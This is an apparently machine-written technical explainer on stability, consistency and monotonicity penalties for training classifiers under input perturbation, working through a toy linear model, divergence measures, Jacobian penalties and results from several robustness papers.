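# Training classifiers with stability and monotonicity penalties under input perturbation

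## What a stability or monotonicity penalty is

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a row of measurements, to one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers train a neural network to do this by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on labelled examples. In ordinary training, the loss depends only on how well the network predicts the labels of unmodified examples. A stability penalty is an extra term in the loss that grows when the network's output changes under a perturbation, which is a change to the input such as noise, blur, an altered feature or added text. A monotonicity penalty grows only when the output moves in a forbidden direction as a chosen input quantity increases, such as when a credit model lowers an applicant's score as their income rises. Many papers call stability penalties consistency regularisation.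 *Consistency Regularization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes the basic method, which is to perturb an image in a way that preserves its meaning and penalise the classifier's sensitivity to that perturbation.

### The penalised objective

The last layer of a classifier computes one score per class, the logit $z_c$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{z_{c'}}},$$

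and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. The usual classification loss is cross-entropy, which for a single example equals $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class and the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the network puts all its probability on the true class, and it grows without bound as that probability approaches zero.

A simple example is a model with two features and the score $s = x_1 + 2x_2$. The score is the logit of the positive class, and the logit of the negative class is fixed at 0, so softmax gives the positive class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The feature $x_1$ is a durable cue, whose relation to the label holds wherever the data come from. The feature $x_2$ is a brittle cue that predicts the label well in the training data but may fail elsewhere, and the model gives it twice the weight. At the input (1, 1), the logit is 3 and the probability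 is 0.953. Lowering $x_2$ by 1 reduces the logit to 1 and the probability to 0.731. The model predicts the positive class both times, but if that is the true class, the cross-entropy rises from 0.049 to 0.313.

A stability penalty makes this movement itself part of the loss. Write $x$ for the anchor (the unperturbed input), $x'$ for its perturbed copy and $\theta$ for the network's parameters. The objective is then

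$$L(\theta) = L_0(x, y; \theta) + \lambda\, R(x, x'; \theta),$$

where $L_0$ is the classification loss, $R$ the penalty, and $\lambda$ the penalty weight. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, used this form with random pixel noise as the perturbation. The sum also accommodates penalties that need no second copy: Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, added a term built from the derivatives of the logits with respect to the input. A monotonicity penalty takes the place of $R$ in the same way. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives back ordinary training. At the other extreme, a network that returns the same output for every input has a stability penalty of zero and is useless, so the classification loss has to stay in the sum.

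Many penalties need a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_c P_c \log \frac{P_c}{Q_c}.$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it depends on their order. For the two outputs of the toy model, it is 0.170 with the anchor's distribution first and 0.273 with the perturbed one first. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric. It is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$, where $M = (P+Q)/2$ is the midpoint. It equals 0.050 here and cannot exceed $\log 2$, about 0.693. Both divergences are in common use, as is the squared distance between logits, according to the survey of earlier work in *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (2020).

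Penalties in this literature are not always named accurately. Zheng and colleagues describe their penalty for classifiers as a KL divergence, but their formula is the cross-entropy between the two outputs, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the anchor's distribution. For the toy pair, the cross-entropy is 0.361, of which 0.191 is the anchor's entropy and would remain even if the two outputs were identical. The entropy term is harmless if training holds the anchor's output fixed, but otherwise the penalty also rewards confident predictions on the anchor.

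With the KL divergence as $R$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the objective for the toy pair is 0.049 + 0.017 = 0.066. The toy model obeys the rule "the score must never fall as $x_2$ rises" everywhere, so a monotonicity penalty for that rule would add nothing, but a model can be monotone in a feature and still be far too sensitive to it.

### Stable, correct and robust

Accuracy is the share of inputs from some distribution that a classifier labels correctly. In *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, Jin and Rinard (2020) call a classifier $f$ stable at $x$ with radius $\varepsilon$ if $f(x') = f(x)$ for every $x'$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Unlike accuracy and robustness, stability does not depend on the true label. A classifier $f$ is robust at $x$ if it gives every such $x'$ the correct label.

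It follows that a classifier is robust at an input exactly when it is stable and correct there. If every point in the neighbourhood gets the right label, then so does $x$, and all the labels agree. Conversely, if all the labels agree and the one at $x$ is right, they are all right. This assumes that the true label is the same throughout the neighbourhood, which is reasonable for faint noise but much less so for heavy blur. Jin and Rinard also state a version for real-valued outputs, but it is only approximate, because an output can be slightly off its target and still be within the permitted error at every nearby point.

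In the toy model, an opponent who can move each feature by up to $\varepsilon$ can lower the score at (1, 1) to $3 - 3\varepsilon$, so the predicted label is stable for every $\varepsilon$ below 1. This calculation doesn't depend on the true class, so if the true class at (1, 1) is negative, the prediction is wrong but equally stable.

Papers use these words differently. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) calls a classifier "robust" at an input if its label stays constant in a ball around that input, right or wrong, and "astute" if the label is also correct. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes that only a constant classifier has a guaranteed radius of stability at every possible input. Any other classifier has a decision boundary, and arbitrarily small perturbations can change the label of inputs next to it. Requiring stability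 therefore makes sense only around realistic inputs. Jin and Rinard train for stability there, including at inputs the network misclassifies, on the hypothesis that robustness will follow if accuracy and stability each improve.

Whether it follows depends on which predictions the penalty keeps stable. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts pairs of predictions into five states.

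| State | Anchor | Perturbed copy | Label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained correctness | right | right | no |
| Persistent error | wrong | same wrong label | no |
| Harmful flip | right | wrong | yes |
| Correction | wrong | right | yes |
| Changed error | wrong | another wrong label | yes |

Accuracy on the perturbed copies differs from accuracy on the anchors only because of corrections and harmful flips. Training that suppresses label changes can prevent both. Accuracy on the copies rises when a prediction stays correct instead of flipping to an error, and falls when it stays wrong instead of being corrected, but measured stability improves in both cases.

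Errors that persist under perturbation can be common. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six mild changes, including a two-degree rotation and light JPEG compression, and recorded how often the predicted label stayed the same. For a small image network that they trained from scratch on retinal scans, the label stayed the same 95.3% of the time, while accuracy was 75.3%. Two other networks had nearly the same accuracy, 74.2% and 73.9%, but their labels stayed the same 87.7% and 81.3% of the time, so accuracy was a poor guide to stability in this case. The 95.3% is slightly inflated because the rotation left these tiny images unchanged; without it the figure would be about 94.4%. Some diseases also made up a much smaller share of the training data than of the test data, and correcting for that closed about 40%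 of the average gap between accuracy and consistency across the retinal models. None of these networks was trained with a stability penalty, so stability and accuracy can diverge even without one.

Language models also produce stable errors. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), 5.24% of 23,170 observations were highly consistent across perturbed versions of a question but incorrect, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to all three versions. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) gives examples of the reverse, in which the model Qwen3-8B solved a problem correctly although its answers varied a good deal under perturbation.

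### Augmentation and architecture

Data augmentation also uses perturbed copies, but it treats them as additional training examples and applies the classification loss to each copy using the anchor's label. A stability penalty compares the copy's output with the anchor's output and ignores the label. If the true class at (1, 1) is negative, the toy model's move from 0.953 to 0.731 is an improvement, but the penalty is still 0.170. Augmentation would push both outputs towards the true class. However, a penalty works on unlabelled inputs and can disrupt training less. When Zheng and colleagues trained an image-ranking network on noisy copies as ordinary examples, its score fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 and then 5,065 as the noise grew. They attributed this to underfitting and applied the classification loss only to the anchors.

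There is a theoretical case for the penalty too, in a simple setting. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, analysed linear regression with $d$ features, $N$ examples and noise variance $\sigma^2$, under perturbations that never alter the correct answer. If the penalty is strong enough to force exact agreement, the expected excess error is

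$$\frac{(d - d_{\text{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{N},$$

where $d_{\text{aug}}$ counts the directions in which the perturbations move the data. Training on labelled copies gives $(d - d_{\text{aug}} + d')\,\sigma^2/N$ instead, with $d'$ somewhere between 0 and $d_{\text{aug}}$. Exact agreement strikes the perturbed directions out of the problem, whereas labelled copies leave the model to learn from noisy data that those directions do not matter. With 30 features, 50 examples, unit noise and 25 perturbed directions, the penalty gives an error of 0.1 and augmentation anything up to 0.6. The theorem measures error on the training inputs and their copies, so it is a result about using data efficiently and does not reach new distributions.

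Augmentation and stability penalties differ less than these formulas suggest. *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018) shows that augmentation itself acts partly as a penalty, through a term based on the variance of the augmented copies. In the toy model, adding noise of mean zero and small variance $v$ to $x_2$ gives the score a variance of $4v$. To second order, the average cross-entropy over noisy copies is roughly the anchor's loss plus $\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\cdot 4v$. This extra term is $0.09v$ at (1, 1) and, like a stability penalty, has the same value whichever label is true. But the factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks as the model becomes more confident, which weakens the penalty from augmentation.

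A designer can also build the property into the network. When an image shifts, a convolutional network's internal features shift with it, regardless of training, and Yang and colleagues point to designs that hard-code the response to rotation and scaling. In the toy model, forbidding negative weights would guarantee monotonicity. Such a guarantee covers every input, including those unlike the training data. A penalty only reduces violations on the inputs and perturbations used to compute it during training, and it may not eliminate them even there.

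These approaches can be combined, and *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning* (Botev, Bauer and De, 2022) compared several combinations under the same perturbations. The experiment used eight altered copies of each photograph in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Averaging the eight classification losses, which is plain augmentation, gave 79.3% accuracy on unperturbed test images. Averaging the eight sets of logits first, which builds agreement into the combined prediction but lets the network's outputs vary between copies, gave 69.6%. Adding a KL penalty between the copies raised the two methods to 80.1% and 80.4% respectively. These are single training runs, and the gains over plain augmentation are only 0.8 and 1.1 percentage points, but the penalty evidently had an effect that averaging the logits alone did not.

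### Four kinds of test condition

"Performs well on unfamiliar data" can mean at least four things, one of which is performing well under adversarial perturbation. An attacker creates an adversarial perturbation by searching for the small change to the input that does the most damage. At (1, 1) in the toy model, that change lowers both features together.

Corruptions are synthetic, non-adversarial degradations. The common benchmark for images, as *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) describes it, has 15 types, including fog, motion blur, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise, each at five levels of severity. It applies them one at a time, but *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) argues that several often occur together in deployment, so results on isolated corruptions may not generalise.

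A natural shift occurs when the data are collected differently, as when images come from a new hospital, camera or country. No known operation turns the old inputs into the new ones, so a designer cannot simply sample the right perturbation during training. Wei and colleagues studied a case in between, photographs of images displayed on a screen or printed on paper. Their models' responses to synthetic corruptions predicted fairly well which images would fail under mild recapture, but hardly better than chance under the most extreme print conditions.

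The last condition is a shift in a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not at test time. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalizes this by splitting the input into a core part $x^c$ and a spurious part $x^s$. Given the label, the distribution of $x^s$ changes between training and test, while that of $x^c$ stays the same. In an example from *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), every square in the training data is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue, but at test time colour is independent of shape. In the toy model, $x_2$ corresponds to colour. If $x_2$ reverses, a positive example is at (1, −1), the logit is −1, and the model gives the true class a probability of 0.269.

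A classifier that performs well under one condition may not perform well under another. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) starts from an earlier finding that training against adversarial perturbations can reduce performance under distribution shift, and identifies counterexamples with smaller attacks.

Detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is another separate task. A detector only decides whether an input is familiar, and *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) notes that researchers usually treat this as yes-or-no classification. The survey distinguishes inputs from classes the network has never seen from inputs that belong to known classes but come from a new domain. The network can correctly label only the second kind. Kalita and Singh, for instance, used the first kind when they showed photographs of house numbers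 to networks whose ten classes were animals and vehicles. They scored detectors by the probability that a familiar image ranks above an unfamiliar one. A score based on stability reached 0.841, compared with 0.890 for the network's ordinary confidence. Against attacked images, at the smallest attack budget they tried, stability scored higher, at 0.829 compared with 0.370 for confidence. A better detector would not change OOD accuracy, which is the share of correct labels on data from a shifted distribution.

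## Penalising the difference between two outputs

The simplest stability penalty, the output-difference penalty, compares the outputs on an anchor and on a randomly perturbed copy. In a single training step, the training program draws a labelled input, randomly perturbs a copy and runs both through the same network. It multiplies the distance between the two outputs by λ and adds the result to the classification loss. It then computes how fast this sum changes with each parameter (the gradient) and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the sum. In practice, each step averages over a batch of inputs.

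In the toy model, the weights are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$. The anchor is (1, 1), with a positive label, and lowering $x_2$ by 1 gives the copy (1, 0). The logits are $w_1 + w_2 = 3$ and $w_1 = 1$, so their squared difference is $w_2^2 = 4$. Its derivative is 4 with respect to $w_2$ and 0 with respect to $w_1$. The cross-entropy at the anchor has a derivative of −0.047 with respect to each weight. If the penalty is weighted by λ = 0.1, the derivatives of the total loss are −0.047 for $w_1$ and 0.353 for $w_2$. One gradient descent step with a step size of 0.5 changes $w_1$ from 1 to 1.02 and $w_2$ from 2 to 1.82. Without the penalty, both weights would have grown by 0.02.

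The penalty shrank the weight on the brittle cue only because the perturbation altered that cue. If the perturbation had altered the durable cue, $x_1$, the same penalty would have shrunk the weight on $x_1$.

### Stability training

Zheng and colleagues started from naturally occurring failures. In one example, a network gave "fox" a score of 27% on one video frame and 63% on a neighbouring frame that looked identical. Compression, resizing and cropping caused similar jumps. The researchers thought training on each distortion separately was unpromising, because robustness to one kind of perturbation doesn't provide robustness to others. Instead, they used generic noise, adding an independent Gaussian value to every pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1, they searched over noise standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.4 and penalty weights from 0.001 to 1.

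The team computed the classification loss on the anchors only, because including the noisy copies led to underfitting. The underfitting may have arisen because the label loss on a noisy copy pushes the network towards full confidence in the right answer even where the noise has destroyed the evidence, whereas the penalty only pushes the copy's output towards the anchor's, with a strength set by λ. The copies still double the number of inputs that pass through the network. To save time, the team trained without the penalty first and then applied it while adjusting only the final layers, which they found worked as well as using it throughout.

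Two of the three tasks used a network that turns each image into a list of 64 numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. For these tasks, the penalty was the Euclidean distance between the anchor's list and the copy's. The test set for the first task, recognising near-duplicates, paired 650,000 images from Google Image Search with distorted versions of themselves. After stability training, 86% of the pairs with a JPEG copy lay within a distance of 0.1, up from 76%. At 98% precision, recall of the JPEG duplicates rose by 3 percentage points. On the ranking task, the score rose from 7,312 to 7,368 on original images, from 7,286 to 7,360 under JPEG compression and from 7,160 to 7,172 on thumbnails. Zheng and colleagues write that the stabilised network scores higher on distorted images than the ordinary one does on the originals, but the thumbnail result contradicts this.

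The third task was ImageNet classification. Accuracy on the original images was 77.8% without the penalty and 77.9% with it. With the penalty, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 75.7% under moderate JPEG compression and from 61.1% to 67.9% under severe compression. Training with the penalty used only pixel noise, so the benefit carried over to a different perturbation. However, the baseline was an ordinary network, not one trained on labelled noisy images, so the 6.8-point gain under severe compression could come from exposure to noise rather than from the penalty itself.

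### Three distances

The squared difference of logits is the easiest distance to compute, but it also counts changes that don't affect the prediction. For example, adding 1 to every logit in a two-class model gives a squared difference of 2 but doesn't change the probabilities. The KL divergence compares the probabilities, so it is zero in this case. For the toy pair, the KL divergence with the anchor's distribution first is 0.170 nats (using natural logarithms), while the squared logit difference is 4.

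The Jensen–Shannon divergence extends to several copies. For $K$ outputs $P_1, \dots, P_K$ with average $M$, it is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P_1, \dots, P_K) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}(P_k\,\|\,M).$$

AugMix, a training method for corrupted images, applies this formula to an anchor and two copies. Adding a third member to the toy pair at (0, 1), where the logit is 2 and the probability is 0.881, gives a divergence of 0.035. The divergence treats the anchor like any other member. Unlike the other two distances, it has an upper limit, $\log K$, so one very different copy has a limited effect on the loss.

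KL and the squared logit difference are closely related when the change is small. Let $A(z) = \log \sum_c e^{z_c}$, so that $\log p_c = z_c - A(z)$. If the perturbation changes the logits by $\Delta z$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = A(z + \Delta z) - A(z) - \sum_c p_c\,\Delta z_c.$$

The derivative of $A$ with respect to $z_c$ is $p_c$, so the last sum cancels the first-order change in $A$. What remains, to second order, is

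$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta z^{\top} F\, \Delta z, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}.$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher matrix of the anchor's class distribution. The expression equals half the variance of the logit changes, with each class weighted by its probability, so it is zero when every logit changes by the same amount.

For the toy model, the approximation reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)(\Delta s)^2$. When $x_2$ falls by 0.1, this gives 0.00090, close to the exact KL of 0.00096. When $x_2$ falls by 1, it gives 0.090, about half the true value, so the approximation is accurate only for small changes.

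The factor $p(1-p)$ makes KL insensitive to logit changes when the network is confident. A fall in the toy logit from 8 to 6 gives a KL of only 0.0015, although its squared difference is the same as that of a fall from 3 to 1. A KL penalty therefore acts mainly on inputs near a decision boundary, while a squared logit penalty penalises the same logit change equally for all inputs.

### Which output moves

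Training can bring two outputs together by moving either one. In the toy pair, the derivative of the KL penalty is −0.222 with respect to the copy's logit and 0.090 with respect to the anchor's. Training therefore raises the copy's logit and lowers the anchor's, which reduces confidence in a correct prediction. A stop-gradient prevents this by treating the anchor's output as a constant when derivatives are computed. Without a stop-gradient, the cross-entropy formula of Zheng and colleagues has a derivative of −0.045 with respect to the anchor's logit, so training raises that logit instead.

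A stop-gradient also changes which weights move. The copy at (1, 0) has $w_1$ as its logit, so with the anchor's output held constant, the penalty raises $w_1$, the weight on the durable cue, but does not change $w_2$, the weight on the brittle one. A copy with $x_2$ raised to 2 has a logit of 5, and the penalty's derivative with respect to $w_2$ is 0.081, so training lowers $w_2$. With a stop-gradient, it therefore matters that the perturbations both raise and lower $x_2$.

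The anchor's output serves as a label, which is why such penalties have become common where labels are scarce, as Yang and colleagues note. If that output is wrong, the penalty pushes the copy's output towards the same error. For example, if the true class at (1, 1) is negative, a stop-gradient penalty still pushes the copy's probability for the positive class from 0.731 towards 0.953.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FragileFlow*, applied a KL penalty with a stop-gradient on the anchor. They fine-tuned three language models from 2023 and 2024, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions, and tested them on questions with typing errors, distracting text or altered formatting. Besides perturbing the question, their penalty adds random noise to the trainable parameters for the copy's pass through the model. The loss itself is an ordinary KL divergence, and the Fisher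 form serves to analyse it. For small changes, the average penalty is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,a^{\top} F a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(J^{\top} F J),$$

where $a$ is the logit change that the perturbed question causes, $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the trainable parameters, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the parameter noise. Subtracting the average logit change from $a$ and $J$ makes no difference, because $F$ ignores equal changes to all logits.

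The full method has a second term, which penalises probability that leaks repeatedly from the right answer to the same wrong ones. An ablation that removed the KL penalty gives a rough idea of its contribution. With the leakage term alone, accuracy on the worst-scoring answer option rose by an average of 0.48 points over six combinations of model and dataset. Adding the KL penalty increased this gain to 1.52 points and helped in four of the six combinations. Average accuracy on perturbed questions rose by 0.44 points without the KL penalty and 0.68 with it. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs in the main experiments, which was roughly 2 to 10 points for worst-option accuracy on perturbed questions. On CLIP, a model that matches images with text, accuracy under attack rose by 0.33 points without the KL penalty and 0.28 with it. Because the penalty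 combines input and parameter noise, the ablation doesn't show whether the gains come from input stability alone.

### The constant classifier

A constant classifier has a penalty of zero under all three distances. Nguyen and Raff (2018) make the same observation about networks that predict a number in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*. The cross-entropy formula of Zheng and colleagues instead gives a constant classifier a penalty equal to the entropy of its output.

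With two equally common classes, the best constant classifier has a classification loss of 0.693, and its objective is also 0.693 for any penalty weight λ. If all examples resembled the toy pair, the toy model's objective would exceed 0.693 once λ passed about 0.16 with the squared logit difference, or 3.8 with KL. A penalty weight that suits one distance may therefore be far too large or too small for another.

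Nguyen and Raff also tried to avoid penalising changes that ought to happen. Their penalty ignores any change in output smaller than the difference between the example's target value and that of its nearest neighbour in the training data. The size of the perturbation depends on the distance to that neighbour, so perturbations are smaller in regions with many examples. This allowance makes sense for numerical targets, which normally vary a little between examples. It is less useful for class labels, because near neighbours usually share a label and the allowance is then zero.

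### Separating the penalty from the perturbed copies

A network trained with a penalty has processed perturbed inputs, and this alone might improve its accuracy on them. A fair comparison therefore needs a network trained on the same copies with labels and no penalty. The two kinds of training overlap, and for any perturbed copy the definitions of cross-entropy and KL give the exact relation

$$-\log p'_y = -\log p_y + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') + \sum_c (p_c - y_c)\,\Delta z_c,$$

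where $y_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For the toy pair with a positive label, this is 0.313 = 0.049 + 0.170 + 0.095. The classification loss on a labelled copy thus already contains a KL penalty with a weight of 1. The last term depends on the label, but it averages to zero if the perturbation raises each logit as much as it lowers it. An explicit penalty adds something when it uses another weight, another distance or a stop-gradient, or when the perturbation shifts the logits systematically.

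In *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran this comparison on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered texture by removing fine detail, rotated the images, or changed their contrast. For rotation, training used only the original images and copies turned by 60 degrees, while the tests also included rotations of 15, 30 and 45 degrees. Worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if the network classifies every version of it correctly. The table gives clean accuracy followed by worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

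| Perturbation | No copies | Labelled copies | Copies and squared logit penalty | Copies and KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 88.5 / 38.3 | 86.3 / 76.5 | 82.0 / 79.4 | 84.6 / 75.6 |
| Rotation | 88.5 / 15.3 | 81.1 / 49.0 | 78.1 / 51.1 | 80.4 / 46.6 |
| Contrast | 88.5 / 54.5 | 85.2 / 77.7 | 86.9 / 83.4 | 83.4 / 79.5 |

Labelled copies account for most of the improvement. The squared logit penalty adds 2.9, 2.1 and 5.7 points of worst-case accuracy on the three perturbations, but lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points for texture and 3.0 for rotation. The KL penalty does worse than labelled copies alone on two of the three, although its results vary by several points between runs. On MNIST with altered texture, it averaged 68.7% with a spread of 41 points, while every other method scored above 98%. One collapsed run among a few successful ones would produce these figures.

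Wang and colleagues also tried the sum of absolute differences, cosine similarity and two distances learned by an auxiliary network. They favoured the squared difference overall, though absolute differences performed almost as well. Unlike KL, both penalties stay strong when the network is confident, which may explain part of their advantage.

The same experiments measured invariance directly. For each version of an image, the test retrieves the most similar outputs among all versions of all test images in that class, and records how many come from the same original. On CIFAR-10 with altered texture, the score was 94.1% with labelled copies and 100% with the squared penalty. For rotation, the scores were nearly the same, at 54.6% and 55.2%. High worst-case accuracy did not require high invariance, because a network can assign every version of an image to the right class while giving those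 versions quite different outputs. On MNIST with altered contrast, one of the learned distances gave a worst-case accuracy of 97.7% and an invariance score of only 20.0%.

The theorem of Yang and colleagues gives a reason to expect an advantage from the penalty, but it assumes that perturbations never change the right answer. They also studied a linear regression in which perturbing 20 directions was harmless but perturbing more changed the right answer. Exact agreement would then force the model to ignore useful features, so the penalty weight has to stay finite. With 24 perturbed directions and one copy per example, the best weight was 3.2, and at that weight the penalty gave a lower error than training on labelled copies. Training on labelled copies has no such weight to adjust, and it gives each copy exactly the anchor's label, which is wrong in this case. Yang and colleagues suggest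 that this explains why training with few labels commonly uses strong perturbations for the consistency penalty but only weak ones when the network's own predictions serve as labels. They also report an advantage for the penalty on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, using the same copies for both methods.

### Two perturbed copies and no anchor

An output-difference penalty can also compare two perturbed copies of an input with each other. Jin and Rinard derived this design from manifold regularisation, an older method that assumes realistic inputs occupy a small, smooth region of the space of possible inputs. The method penalises squared differences between the outputs on pairs of training examples, and gives more weight to pairs that are similar. This does not work on CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training images lie so far apart that nearly all the weights would be close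 to zero.

Jin and Rinard made two perturbed copies of each image. For the first, they chose a random sign for every pixel value and added or subtracted 8/255 accordingly. For the second, they reversed all the signs. One penalty was the squared difference between the network's outputs on the two copies, and the original image was used only in the classification loss. A second penalty compared the network's internal units, each of which either passes its input on or blocks it, and grew when the two copies activated different units. They gradually increased the perturbation size and the weights of both penalties during training, which took three hours on one graphics processor. Standard adversarial training, which searches at every step for perturbed copies that increase the classification loss, took 80 hours.

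The tests used an attacker who could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. An image that the network misclassifies without an attack also counts as a failure under attack, so dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy gives the share of correct predictions that stay correct under attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct predictions that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
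| Both penalties | 69.95% | 40.54% | 58% |
| Output-difference penalty only | 34.74% | 20.11% | 58% |
| Internal-unit penalty only | 90.24% | 24.87% | 28% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 52% |

With the output-difference penalty alone, the network kept the same share of its correct predictions under attack as with the full method, but it classified only half as many clean images correctly. Its clean accuracy of 34.74% suggests that the penalty had pushed it some way towards the constant solution. A smaller penalty weight might have kept more accuracy, but the ablation includes only one setting. The full method's accuracy under attack fell from 40.54% to 36.90% when a stronger combination of attacks was used. For a much smaller network trained with both penalties, an exact verification program proved that 21.04% of test images were safe from any attack of this size.

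Jin and Rinard's full method came within about 5 points of adversarial training's accuracy under the standard attack and took a small fraction of the computing time, but its clean accuracy was 17 points lower.

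## Penalising input derivatives

An output-difference penalty depends on which perturbed copies the training program draws. When the perturbation is small random noise, the average penalty over all possible copies has a simple formula, which training can use without making any copies. The formula involves the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every input feature. A derivative penalty penalises the size of such derivatives. It differs from a penalty on a derivative's sign, which is used to encourage monotonicity, and from a penalty on the gradient with respect to the network's weights.

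### From noise to the Jacobian

Let $f(x)$ be the list of $C$ logits and $J$ the Jacobian at $x$, with entries $J_{ci} = \partial z_c/\partial x_i$. For a small perturbation $\epsilon$, Hoffman and colleagues use the first-order approximation $f(x+\epsilon) \approx f(x) + J\epsilon$. If the entries of $\epsilon$ are independent Gaussian values with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared change is

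$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\epsilon)-f(x)\|^2 \approx \mathbb{E}\,[\epsilon^\top J^\top J\,\epsilon] = \sum_{i,j}(J^\top J)_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[\epsilon_i\epsilon_j] = \sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(J^\top J) = \sigma^2\|J\|_F^2.$$

Only the $i=j$ terms of the double sum remain, because $\mathbb{E}[\epsilon_i\epsilon_j]$ is $\sigma^2$ when $i=j$ and zero otherwise. The squared Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $J$. A squared logit penalty on noisy copies with weight $\lambda$ therefore acts much like a penalty on $\|J\|_F^2$ with weight $\lambda\sigma^2$, as long as the noise is small enough that the neglected terms of order $\sigma^4$ don't matter.

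In the toy model, the positive logit has derivatives 1 and 2, and the negative logit's derivatives are both zero, so $\|J\|_F^2 = 5$. Noise changes the score by $\epsilon_1 + 2\epsilon_2$, whose variance is $\sigma^2 + 4\sigma^2 = 5\sigma^2$. The formula is exact here because the score is linear.

The penalty $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ has derivatives 2 and 4 with respect to the two weights, so training shrinks both. The output-difference penalty shrank only $w_2$, because its copies altered only $x_2$. The Jacobian penalty treats all input directions alike, so it reduces the weight on the durable cue as well as the brittle one. Hoffman and colleagues point out that for any linear model the Jacobian penalty is ordinary weight decay, the standard penalty on the sum of squared weights. Any advantage it has over weight decay must therefore come from the network's nonlinearity.

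### Three early versions

Penalising input derivatives is an older idea than deep learning. Hoffman and colleagues trace it to double backpropagation, which Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun described in *Improving Generalization Performance Using Double Backpropagation* (1992). Double backpropagation penalises the squared length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. One backward pass computes that gradient, and a second pass computes how the gradient depends on the parameters. Drucker and LeCun wanted to improve accuracy on new examples from the same distribution rather than robustness.

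In the same year, Simard, Victorri, LeCun and Denker published *Tangent Prop*, which penalises the derivative only in chosen directions. The designer chooses a harmless transformation, such as a slight rotation, and works out the direction $t$ in which it moves the pixels. The penalty is $\|Jt\|^2$. If the designer of the toy model knows that $x_2$ is unreliable, $t = (0, 1)$ gives a penalty of $w_2^2 = 4$ and does not penalise $w_1$.

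Christopher Bishop's *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995) connected derivative penalties to augmentation. For a network with a single output $f$, a target $y$ and squared error, expanding the loss on noisy labelled copies to second order gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(x+\epsilon)-y\big)^2 \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(f-y)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 (f-y)\,\Delta f,$$

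where $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $f$. The middle term is a derivative penalty. The last term can be negative, but Bishop showed that it drops out near the minimum of the loss, because there the output matches the average target for each input and $f-y$ averages to zero. The equivalence therefore needs faint noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to fit the average target. Without them, noisy training and a derivative penalty are different methods.

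### What each penalty leaves alone

The gradient of the classification loss combines the rows of the Jacobian:

$$\nabla_x L_0 = \sum_c (p_c - y_c)\,\nabla_x z_c,$$

with $y_c$ again marking the true class. When the network is confident and right, every factor $p_c - y_c$ is close to zero, so the loss gradient is close to zero however large the Jacobian is. Multiplying both toy weights by 4 shows the effect. The model still predicts the same label everywhere, but its logit at (1, 1) rises from 3 to 12.

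| Quantity at (1, 1) | Weights 1 and 2 | Weights 4 and 8 | Leaves unpenalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the loss gradient | 0.011 | 0.000000003 | Sensitivity where the model is confident and right |
| Squared norm of the logit Jacobian | 5 | 80 | Changes beyond the immediate neighbourhood |
| Largest curvature of the loss | 0.23 | 0.0005 | Steady slopes, however steep |

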